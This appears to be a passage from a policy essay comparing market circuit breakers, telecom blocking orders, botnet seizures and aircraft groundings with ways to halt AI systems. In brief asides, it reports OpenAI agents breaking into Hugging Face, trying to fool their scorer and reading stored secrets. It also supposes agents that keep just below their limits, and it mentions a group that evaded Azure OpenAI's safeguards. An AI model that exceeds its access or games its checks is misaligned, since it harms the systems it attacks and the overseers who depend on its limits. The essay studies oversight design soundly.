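Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It relied on an order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In late July a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. The old function no longer detected when an order was complete. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., 212 small customer orders triggered it, and it kept sending orders to fill them. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't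 meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had warnings, as OpenAI did before its agents reached Hugging Face. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that positions were growing. The screen didn't show the limits, so they had to know them already.

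Staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and it lost roughly $10 million for each minute they searched.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were collecting, but hadn't linked it to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average rate of growth, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

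The exchanges' own safeguards helped a little. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, said that recently adopted circuit breakers had paused some of the stocks and that clear rules had determined which trades the exchanges could cancel, according to CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012). The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six smaller stocks, including Wizzard Software, which had jumped from $3.50 to above $14. Most of the 154 stocks probably moved too little to trigger a breaker, so Knight could lose heavily while the wider market seemed to work normally.

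### Limits that apply before an order leaves

An SEC rule, 15c3-5, already required brokers to prevent this. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must, among other things:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set beforehand
- reject orders that look wrong in price or size, or that duplicate others
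- keep unauthorised people off the trading systems
- report completed trades to surveillance staff immediately

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker may change a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker can use software from an exchange or another outside supplier, but not from the customer whose trades the software checks. These rules matter because a trader who is losing money has good reason to want a higher limit.

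Each broker, rather than the SEC, sets the dollar figures. It bases them on the customer's finances and trading habits and must be able to justify them. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight's chief executive had signed such a certificate five months before the failure. It stated only that the company had "processes" for complying, which the SEC treated as a drafting mistake. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's losses from the software failure.

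The American rule doesn't mention a kill switch, a control that stops a system's trading at once, though the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it malfunctioned. Since 2018, European rules have explicitly required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

A pre-trade limit acts within a fraction of a second because someone set it in advance and every order must pass the broker's check to reach the exchange. It also measures risk in dollars, which a computer can add up. AI agents' actions don't all pass through a single checkpoint like this. OpenAI's agents, for instance, got online through a software-package service. A company can cap the payments its agent makes or the records it reads in an hour, but must work out for itself which of the agent's tools could do harm.

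### Market-wide circuit breakers

Exchanges also halt trading across the whole market when prices fall too far. The American system measures the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, from the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, lists the three thresholds.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
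| 13% | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. Traders therefore know before the market opens how large a fall would halt trading and for how long, and no official has to judge whether a fall is justified.

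The exchanges first adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The version in force on 6 May 2010 failed to stop that day's "flash crash", according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. American share prices dropped about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, but the lowest threshold for a halt was then 10%.

The SEC first responded by testing trading pauses for single stocks. On 31 May 2012 it approved a replacement called "Limit Up-Limit Down" as a one-year pilot, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2019. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, describes how exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. In the version the SEC approved, the band is 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for most others,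 and it widens around the opening and the close.

If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can trade them below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Mistaken orders usually disappear within the 15 seconds, and the price reflects any real change in the company's value once trading resumes.

AI has no single measure that, like the S&P 500, everyone accepts and can see at any moment, and the nonprofits' proposed cap on capability would need one. Narrower triggers are easier to find, such as unusual outgoing traffic from a server or the number of accounts an agent has touched. The company hosting the server can measure these and shut it down in response, as the host did in the invented case of the clinic, but it can't see what the same agent is doing on another company's machines.

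### Whether halts calm a market or hasten selling

A trading halt gives traders time to check whether bad news is true and to raise cash. But traders who see prices nearing the level that triggers a halt have a reason to sell first, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The New York Stock Exchange's circuit breakers first stopped trading on 27 October 1997. The thresholds were then set in points of the Dow Jones index. By 2:36 p.m. the index had fallen 350 points, and the exchange closed for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index took only 24 minutes to reach the second threshold, a fall of 550 points, and the exchange closed for the day. The economists Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz studied trading around that day and found that people had hurried to place orders before the closure.

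In 1998 the SEC approved much higher thresholds for halting stock trading. The market had risen so much that a fall of about 4% was enough to reach the first of the old thresholds. The exchanges had been concerned that the old thresholds stopped trading too early and might set off panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*.

China's attempt went worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and when trading resumed after the halt, it reached 7% within about two minutes. After the first halt, sellers knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next morning, which gave them a reason to sell quickly. Regulators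 suspended the system that night, after four trading days.

There is also evidence that a halt can help. During the flash crash, an automatic control stopped trading in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 for five seconds. The contract's price steadied and began to rise when trading resumed. Individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, which had no such pause, and a few briefly sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

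Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* lists four days on which the current 7% breaker has stopped the American market: 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, and never reached the second threshold. A working group from the exchanges and the trading industry concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, its members were partly judging their own system, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

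The American design still looks better than China's because it leaves six percentage points between its first two thresholds and reopens trading quickly after each. A halt is most likely to cause a rush when the next threshold is close and would bring a long closure.

A threshold for AI could also cause a rush. A developer that expects an order to stop a model can publish the weights first. No court can reverse that, whereas an investor who sells early out of fear can buy the shares back. An agent that learns its limit could also stay just below it, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face aimed to fool their scorer.

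### Suspending one company's shares for ten days

When the SEC doubts what a company has told investors, it can suspend trading in the company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. Typical grounds include missing financial reports and doubts about the accuracy of public information, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin: Trading Suspensions*. The public may learn little at first. When the SEC suspended trading in TJGC Group Limited in October 2026, it gave no reasons in its notice and left the details to a separate filing (*SEC Suspends Trading in TJGC Group Limited*, 2026).

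In the 1970s the SEC suspended trading in one company's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* in 1978 that the law allows only ten days for any single set of circumstances, even if the agency repeatedly finds that the danger continues. Elsewhere in the same law, Congress had required notice and a chance to be heard for longer measures, and the Court refused to let the agency avoid those requirements by issuing a series of short orders.

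A trading suspension can still harm a company after it ends. If a share trades outside the main exchanges, brokers generally can't resume quoting a price for it until one of them has filed fresh information about the company and a regulator has cleared it. Review can also be slow. Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court* reported that the SEC rejected a small company's request to end a suspension years after imposing it during the Covid pandemic. Commissioner Hester Peirce agreed with the result but wrote that suspended companies should be able to go straight to a federal appeals court.

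The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic had no end date. Under the SEC's limit, it would have lapsed after 29 June, the day before Commerce lifted the controls, so the limit would have saved Anthropic's customers very little time. But Anthropic would have negotiated knowing that its models could return at the end of the month even if the talks failed, and it might have promised the government less.

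### Cancelling the nickel trades

When the price of nickel ran out of control on 8 March 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) halted trading and also cancelled eight hours of trades that buyers and sellers had already agreed.

Several companies had sold nickel they would have to buy later, betting heavily that the price would fall. When the price rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they rushed to buy, which pushed it up further. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (2024) records the morning of 8 March 2022 almost minute by minute.

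| London time, 8 March 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:49 | With the price around $60,000 a tonne, staff switch off the automatic price bands |
| 05:30 | Matthew Chamberlain, the chief executive, wakes and checks the market |
| 05:50 | He concludes that the market is disorderly |
| 06:08 | The price peaks at $101,365, against $48,078 at the previous close |
| 07:24 | The clearing house works out that members would owe $19.75 billion by 09:00 |
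| 08:15 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 | The LME cancels every trade made since midnight |

The clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in every trade on the LME and pays if either defaults. To cover that risk, it collects deposits, called margin, which rise with the price. Executives expected at least five members to default on the $19.75 billion in margin. The clearing house would then have had to buy nickel to close those members' bets, driving the price up and causing more defaults. Its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called this a "death spiral".

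The executives considered letting the trades stand but collecting margin at the previous day's price, which would have cost members only $570 million more. Farnham refused because the clearing house would have guaranteed trades at up to $100,000 a tonne with deposits based on $48,000.

The investment firm Elliott, which lost about $456 million of profit, argued that the LME should have heard from the traders it was about to hurt, especially as others had phoned Chamberlain that morning with worries about margin. The judges said that a meeting open to everyone would have taken most of the day, and that few traders would have discussed their positions in front of rivals. The 08:15 notice had also warned that the LME might reverse earlier trades. Four hours was probably long enough to invite written comments, but Elliott couldn't identify any comment that might have changed the decision.

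According to the LME's *Judicial review* page, the first court judgment came on 29 November 2023, almost 21 months after the trades. The appeal judgment followed on 7 October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 January 2025. The LME won each time. Tobin and Desai (2023), in *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*, quote Elliott's complaint that the first ruling left "an absence of trade certainty prior to settlement". The objection is fair, because traders use exchanges partly to be sure that a deal will hold.

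Chamberlain could act the same morning because the LME's rules, which Elliott had accepted as a condition of trading there, let the exchange halt trading after a sharp price movement and cancel trades in exceptional cases. British law also protects exchanges from damages for regulatory decisions unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights. Few chief executives would cancel a customer's $456 million profit in a morning if they might have to repay it. A cloud company that cuts off a dangerous AI model can limit its customer's claims by contract, but the contract doesn't bind outsiders who depended on the model.

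The clearing house also made cancellation possible, because it had to process every trade and hadn't finished processing Elliott's. An AI agent's emails and file transfers aren't usually held by a third party before they take effect.

The LME's response was weakest between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m., when only fairly junior staff were on duty. The LME had trained them to look for mistaken orders and runaway algorithms, not for a market that genuine trades had made dangerous. When they saw that the trades were genuine, they switched off the price bands that were slowing the market's movement. Only senior managers could declare the market disorderly, and nobody alerted them. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange £9.2 million.

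The LME has since limited daily price movements to 15%, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025). On 8 March that limit would have held nickel at about $55,290 while Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, was still asleep. But it would also have stopped trading above about $33,260 on 7 March, when nickel rose 69% and Chamberlain thought the market was reacting sensibly to the war.

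### Keeping a failed bank's contracts in place

Ending contracts abruptly can itself cause damage. Large banks hold huge numbers of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. These usually let one side end the contract if the other fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the law let its trading partners do so immediately. Within about two months they had ended more than 700,000 of roughly 900,000 contracts.

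American law handles the failure of an ordinary bank differently. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes over the bank as its receiver, and the bank's trading partners can't end their derivatives because of the failure until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day. If the FDIC moves the contracts to a sound bank before then, the partners lose that right permanently. The FDIC must move all of a partner's contracts or none, so it can't keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest. A partner can still end a contract if the bank misses a payment. In 2010, Congress extended this short stay to large financial firms like Lehman if the government takes them over.

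A foreign court might not apply an American stay on ending contracts, so since 2017 regulators have required the largest banks to write the stay into their contracts. Trading partners in London or Tokyo have therefore agreed to it themselves, much as traders in London agreed to the LME's power to cancel trades.

When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, the stay gave the FDIC until 5 p.m. on Monday, and the FDIC opened a replacement bank that Monday morning. But the stay covers only derivatives and similar contracts and begins only when a bank fails, so it could not stop depositors from withdrawing $42 billion on the Thursday before the closure.

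Parler received its notice on a Saturday. If cloud customers had the same protection, starting when the supplier gives notice, the site would have stayed online until Monday afternoon instead of going offline on Sunday night. Its lawyers would have filed their motion while the site was still running. But the judge took ten days to rule, and the stay would have expired on the first of them.

A one-day stay is enough for a bank because a public body has taken charge of it, can keep paying its bills and may already have a buyer. Nobody takes over a cloud customer accused of breaking the rules, so during a stay the supplier would have to keep serving the people whose conduct it objects to. That would be tolerable if the dispute were over a late payment, but dangerous if the customer's AI agents were attacking other systems.

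### Bankruptcy's automatic stay

A company that isn't a bank can protect itself by filing for bankruptcy. In the United States, the filing bars creditors from collecting old debts or seizing the company's property, without a judge's ruling. This automatic stay generally lasts until the case ends or a judge lifts it. If a creditor asks the judge to lift the stay so it can seize property, the stay ends 30 days after the request unless the judge extends it. The judge can lift it sooner, and without a hearing, to prevent irreparable damage. The stay didn't cover Lehman's derivatives because Congress had exempted most financial contracts.

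The stay also does little to stop a government from enforcing safety law. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Florida could keep seeking limits on ChatGPT, though it would need the bankruptcy court's permission to collect a fine.

Under a special bankruptcy rule, a utility supplying electricity, gas, water or a similar service can't cut off a customer just because the customer is bankrupt or has unpaid bills from before the bankruptcy. The customer must offer a deposit or other assurance that it will pay for new service within 20 days, or 30 in a reorganisation. Telecoms law also limits disconnection of solvent customers. The bankruptcy statute doesn't define a utility, but Congress wrote the rule with local monopolies in mind, whose customers can't easily go elsewhere. The rule probably doesn't cover a cloud company, because it has competitors, even though an AI developer may need weeks to find as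 many processors somewhere else.

The general stay would help that developer more. AWS's standard agreement lists insolvency among its grounds for suspending a customer, but bankruptcy law usually makes such clauses unenforceable. A bankrupt customer's rights under its cloud contract count as its property, so the supplier generally needs a judge's permission to end the contract, even if the customer has breached it. The customer still has to pay for what it uses after filing for bankruptcy.

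British law is more specific about computing. Since 2015 it has treated data storage and processing, software and website hosting as essential supplies for an insolvent company run by a court-supervised administrator. The supplier can't demand payment of old bills as a condition of continuing, or end the contract because of the insolvency. It may stop if the administrator agrees, if new bills go unpaid for 28 days, or if a court accepts that continuing would cause it hardship. An AI start-up in administration could therefore probably keep its models running on rented machines while it looked for a buyer, whereas a solvent one would have only the notice period in its contract.

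## Telecoms and the internet: blocking orders, seizures and limits on disconnection

Phone companies face rules that no cloud company does. An American carrier needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it withdraws service from a community, and the FCC can order other carriers to refuse calls from one that lets illegal calls through. In February 2024 the FCC took the first steps towards blocking a carrier, after thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in an AI copy of President Biden's voice.

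### The Biden robocalls

The calls took one weekend to prepare. On Saturday 20 January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a street magician who knew how to use AI voice software. The magician sent back a recording 76 minutes later and received $150, according to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024). In the recording, an AI imitation of Biden's voice urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" instead of voting in the state's presidential primary on Tuesday.

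Kramer hired a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, to send the message on Sunday evening. He had the calls display the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was urging people to write in Biden's name. He asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m., and by 7:12 p.m. the company had made 9,581 of them, or about 168 a minute if it started on time.

| Date, 2024 | Event | Days after the calls |
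|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Voice Broadcasting makes the calls | 0 |
| 22 January | The former party chair complains to the state; the White House says the recording is fake | 1 |
| 23 January | New Hampshire votes | 2 |
| 6 February | The state and the FCC issue their first orders | 16 |
| 23 May | The FCC proposes fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for the carrier Lingo Telecom | 123 |
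| 21 August | Lingo settles for $1 million | 213 |
| 26 September | The FCC fines Kramer $6 million | 249 |

Only the public warnings came before the vote. Biden, whose name wasn't on the ballot, won on write-in votes. ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the voice, suspended the account responsible within a week of the calls.

State investigators had the calls traced back through the phone network to Lingo, which had put 3,978 of them onto the network for a Texas company, Life Corporation. Lingo suspended Life once it learned of the investigation, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), which doesn't give the date of the suspension.

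On 6 February the office ordered Life to stop breaking the state's election law, and the FCC told Lingo to stop supporting illegal robocalls. The FCC also notified every American carrier that it could refuse Lingo's calls if Lingo failed to deal with its illegal traffic within 48 hours, or failed within 14 days to put measures in place to keep customers from making more illegal calls (TLP, *FCC Releases Public Notice on Robocall-Related Permissible Blocking of Lingo Telecom*, 2024). The campaign had ended 16 days before the orders, so they could only prevent another one.

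The penalties had mixed results. Kramer never gave a substantive response to the proposed fine, so the FCC imposed it in full. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo agreed to pay half of what the FCC had first sought. Eight months later the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, wrote to Lingo that the company still appeared to be carrying calls from large suspicious campaigns.

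### From a suspect call to a blocked carrier

Since June 2021 most American carriers have had to attach a digitally signed rating to each internet-based call that starts on their networks. Other carriers use the rating, part of a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, to judge how far they can trust the displayed number. An A means the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that link, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad.

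Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A rating. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021 on which Life had ticked a box promising to check its own customers' numbers. The false ratings made other carriers less likely to block the calls. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine for them, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified.

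When an illegal call gets through anyway, the system works in stages. The deadlines below come from the FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a letter of 24 August to the carrier RGTN, and from the FCC's other orders this year.

1. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that the FCC designates, asks the carrier that delivered the call who passed it on. It then puts the same question to that company, and so on back to the caller. Each carrier must reply within 24 hours.
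2. The FCC sends a notice to the carrier that let the calls onto the American network. If that carrier doesn't effectively deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours, other carriers may block everything it sends, after telling the FCC why. It has 14 days to investigate, block the calls and report back.
3. If the answer is inadequate or similar calls continue, the FCC can issue an initial order, which gives the carrier at least 14 more days to respond.
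4. The FCC can issue a final order up to a year after the initial one. Starting 30 days after the final order, every carrier that takes calls directly from the offender must refuse all of them.
5. The FCC can also strike the offender from its Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers certify that they act against illegal calls. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed.

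The 48-hour step works by removing a legal risk for phone companies that block calls. Phone companies have a general duty to carry calls, so one that refuses another's traffic on mere suspicion may break the law. After the FCC's notice, it can refuse without liability under the Communications Act, the main American telecoms law. Blocking is optional at that stage, but the threat of it is serious for a company whose only product is connecting calls.

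A reply due within 24 hours can also take longer than a day, because the clock starts only between 8 a.m. and 5:30 p.m. on working days, according to the telecoms consultancy Vantage Point (2023). The Biden calls ended on a Sunday evening. If the group had sent its first request that night, the reply would have been due at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the day of the vote, and would have covered only the first carrier in the chain.

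In practice, traces can go faster. Joshua Bercu, who runs the traceback group, told a House subcommittee that a chain may include half a dozen carriers or more, but that traces that once took months now take hours or days (Bercu (2025), in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*). In May 2025 the group traced an anonymous threat against a rural school in West Virginia within hours. The police learned that the caller wasn't local, so they could safely clear the school.

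### How long a blocking order takes

If the FCC used the shortest period at every stage, a carrier would lose its connections 58 days after the notice, counting 14 days to report, 14 to answer the initial order and 30 before blocking becomes compulsory. Two recent cases took much longer.

| | Belthrough | SK Teleco |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 September 2025 | 2 December 2025 |
| Initial order | February 2026 | 20 April 2026 |
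| Final order | 12 March 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Days from notice to final order | 183 | 192 |

Belthrough had carried calls impersonating banks, internet providers and the border agency, and it failed to respond meaningfully, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The FCC removed the company from the database when it issued the final order. Other carriers then had 48 hours to cut Belthrough off, except for certain emergency traffic, according to an FCC announcement (2026).

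The later stages mostly enforce the duty to help find callers. By the time other carriers had to cut off SK Teleco, for example, the main issue was its refusal to do so. The calls listed in the FCC's notice, which told people they had ordered a $919.45 PlayStation from Walmart, date from January and February 2025, ten months before the notice. SK Teleco told the FCC that it had blocked the customer behind them that April. But it had left 16 trace requests unanswered, which it blamed on a spam filter, and the FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026) found that it still hadn't answered them a year later.

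The early stages seem to do more good. Kevin Rupy, a telecoms lawyer, told Congress in July about a campaign that made more than five billion car-warranty calls in three months of 2021. After the FCC sent letters and an order telling carriers to act, the calls fell by 80% within 24 hours (Rupy 2026, *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*). Rupy represented Lingo in 2024 and argued against stricter rules, but this figure comes from the FCC's findings. The carriers could act this quickly because they already had the equipment to block calls and knew which ones to look for.

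Offenders adapt, though. Bercu described networks of shell companies that drop one name when regulators catch up with them and start again under another. He credited the system with helping to cut complaints to the Federal Trade Commission by more than 70% since before the 2019 robocall law, but fraud losses rose by 25% to 30% in 2024. Callers had moved to fewer, better-researched live calls, which are harder to spot.

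AI agents can also reach their targets through a chain of companies, each of which knows only its own customer, but American law doesn't require cloud companies to answer trace requests within 24 hours. Suppose it had when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that three companies stood between the two. If Hugging Face had sent a request on Saturday 11 July and each company had taken the full 24 hours, starting on Monday morning, the third would have named OpenAI by Thursday 16 July. That would have been too late to stop the attack, which ended on the Monday, but OpenAI would have found out four days sooner than it did, and three days before its agents read secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

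### Court orders that seize internet addresses

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The computers get their instructions by contacting internet addresses written into the malware. Whoever takes over those addresses can cut the criminal off from all the computers at once.

Microsoft used a court order to disrupt Waledac, a botnet it estimated could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. On 22 February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia granted a temporary restraining order without notice to the unknown operators. The order required VeriSign, which runs the register of all .com names, to cut off 277 .com addresses. Microsoft kept the case secret until the addresses were down, because a warning would have given the operators time to move to new ones.

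The order came quickly because Microsoft had investigated for months and could give the judge an exact list of addresses, and because VeriSign was in Virginia, within the court's reach, even though most of the addresses were registered through companies in China. Microsoft had also arranged for outside researchers to disrupt the direct links between infected machines, which Waledac used as a backup. Without that work, an order against the addresses might have achieved little.

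Rule 65 alone doesn't reach a registry that isn't working with the defendant, so applicants in botnet cases usually also rely on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts require outsiders to help carry out their orders. The same law might reach companies that an order against an AI agent's deployer doesn't cover.

The US Justice Department went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than two million computers and stolen banking passwords. A federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the botnet's control servers with its own and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop the malicious program. The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the government's server had to repeat the command. American machines sent nearly 800,000 requests for instructions on 13 April and under 100,000 on 22 April. Removing the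 program altogether required each owner's consent.

Coreflood had existed for most of a decade before this. A judge can act on such an application within a day or so, but investigators must first map the network, and the botnet's operators can keep stealing while they do.

Microsoft used the same method to protect an AI service in December 2024. That July, it had discovered a group using keys stolen from paying customers to get into its Azure OpenAI service. The group had built software that evaded the safeguards and let others make harmful images, and had sold access to it. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in the Virginia federal court on 19 December, five months after the discovery. By 10 January 2025, when it announced the case, the court had let it seize a website central to the scheme.

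Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself because the models ran on its own machines, but it needed a court order to seize the group's website and collect evidence about who was behind it. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An American court would have trouble punishing any of them, but it could take away a web address they relied on.

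Orders made without hearing the other side can also go badly wrong. In June 2014 a Nevada court gave Microsoft control of 23 addresses belonging to No-IP, a small American company whose customers use it to reach their home computers and cameras. Microsoft wanted to block about 18,000 malicious subaddresses and pass the rest of the traffic through, but its systems couldn't handle the traffic, and millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it and that it would have removed the malicious subaddresses itself. Microsoft returned the addresses within days, and the companies settled on 9 July. Warning No-IP in advance would have been less risky than warning Waledac's operators, since No-IP had no reason to hide anything.

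Perez proposes giving officials emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure level. The botnet cases show that courts can already do part of this when an applicant provides a list of addresses and identifies a company able to disable them. If an agent moves between rented machines, the applicant will have no such list unless someone has been tracking the agent.

### When a phone company wants to stop

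In 1943, Congress added a rule to section 214 of the Communications Act that bars a carrier from discontinuing, reducing or impairing service to a community, or part of one, until the FCC certifies that the public won't suffer. The FCC can authorise a temporary or emergency interruption more quickly.

The carrier must tell its customers and apply to the FCC. Under the pre-2026 rules, most applications took effect automatically on the 31st day after the FCC published them, or on the 60th day if the carrier was dominant in its market. Customers could object in the meantime, and the FCC could suspend automatic approval to review an application more closely. It would then weigh the carrier's costs, the public's need for the service, and the price and quality of the alternatives.

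In July 2025 the FCC proposed relaxing the rules so that companies could replace old copper networks sooner. It released the final version in April 2026 as *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026). According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026), the order overrides state rules that in effect made carriers keep an old voice service running after the FCC had let them drop it. But the FCC strengthened one safeguard, under which the established local phone companies must directly warn the companies that support 911 emergency calls before they retire copper lines.

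The 31-day wait is far longer than the day or so that Parler had to find another host, but Section 214 protects communities rather than individual customers. A carrier that disconnects one subscriber for not paying, or for breaking the rules, doesn't need the FCC's certificate, though state rules usually require some notice. Since 2017 the FCC has also read the section as not covering wholesale customers. If a carrier stops selling capacity to a smaller phone company, the effect on that company's subscribers doesn't oblige the carrier to get permission. An AI developer that rents processors is in the same position as the smaller company.

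The section would fit better if a developer withdrew a model from everyone. If a hospital has built its record-keeping around that model, 31 days' notice and a chance to object could prevent harm, and the developer would usually lose little by waiting. The FCC's test of whether adequate alternatives exist would also make sense, because a hospital with a tested substitute needs less protection.

### Should a cloud company have to keep serving?

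The law treats a phone company as a common carrier, which must serve the public on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination, and this duty limits when it can disconnect customers. Cloud companies have no such duty and can choose their customers. American courts have been moving away from extending the duty, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even home internet access falls outside the FCC's common-carrier rules. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law before an AI developer could claim the same protection against its cloud host.

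The case for such a law depends on how many possible suppliers a customer has. A small website can move to one of dozens of hosts in a few days, but a large AI developer has only a handful of options. A notice rule limited to customers who can't readily replace the service would protect the developer without making every host keep every customer. It would also help the largest customers most, though they can already negotiate their own terms, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave.

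Any such rule would need an exception for security. Telecoms law has a slow version of this exception and a fast one. In an example of the slow version, several US agencies urged the FCC in April 2020 to revoke China Telecom's American licence on national-security grounds. The FCC considered written evidence and arguments, revoked the licence in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop its services. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022. That process is much fairer than the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline within hours, but 18 months is far too long if an agent is already breaking into other systems.

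The FCC's 48-hour notice is a better model for that. A cloud version could let a host block harmful traffic immediately, but require it to warn the customer and allow two days to stop the harmful activity before cutting off the whole account. The host would need legal protection for acting in good faith, as carriers have after an FCC notice. Someone outside the company would also need to confirm that the suspicion was reasonable, and no American agency has that job for AI systems.

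The Belthrough order's exception for emergency traffic is also worth copying. In the hypothetical clinic case, a host required to keep emergency uses running could have stopped the agent's bulk transfers while still letting the hospital's doctors request a single patient's allergy list.

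## Aviation: grounding on early evidence and return by stages

The FCC exempted certain emergency traffic when it cut off the carrier Belthrough. The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in the United States in March 2019 also made an exception, for aircraft already in the air, which could continue to their next planned landing but couldn't take off again. The rest of the fleet stopped flying that afternoon, three days after a crash whose cause was still unknown.

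### Two crashes and a three-day wait

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion fell on MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reading suggests that the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the system malfunctioned. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing worked on new software.

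About a month after the first 737 Max crash, FAA staff privately predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Spread over decades, that is one crash every few years, which may have made waiting some months look tolerable, but the second crash came 132 days after the first.

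On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. The EU's regulator suspended the model's flights at 19:00 UTC on 12 March, about 61 hours after the crash (EASA, *Suspension of Flight Operations*, 2019). Dozens of countries had acted while the FAA was still saying the aircraft was safe (Axios, *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, 2019). President Trump announced the American grounding on the afternoon of 13 March (Reints, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, 2019).

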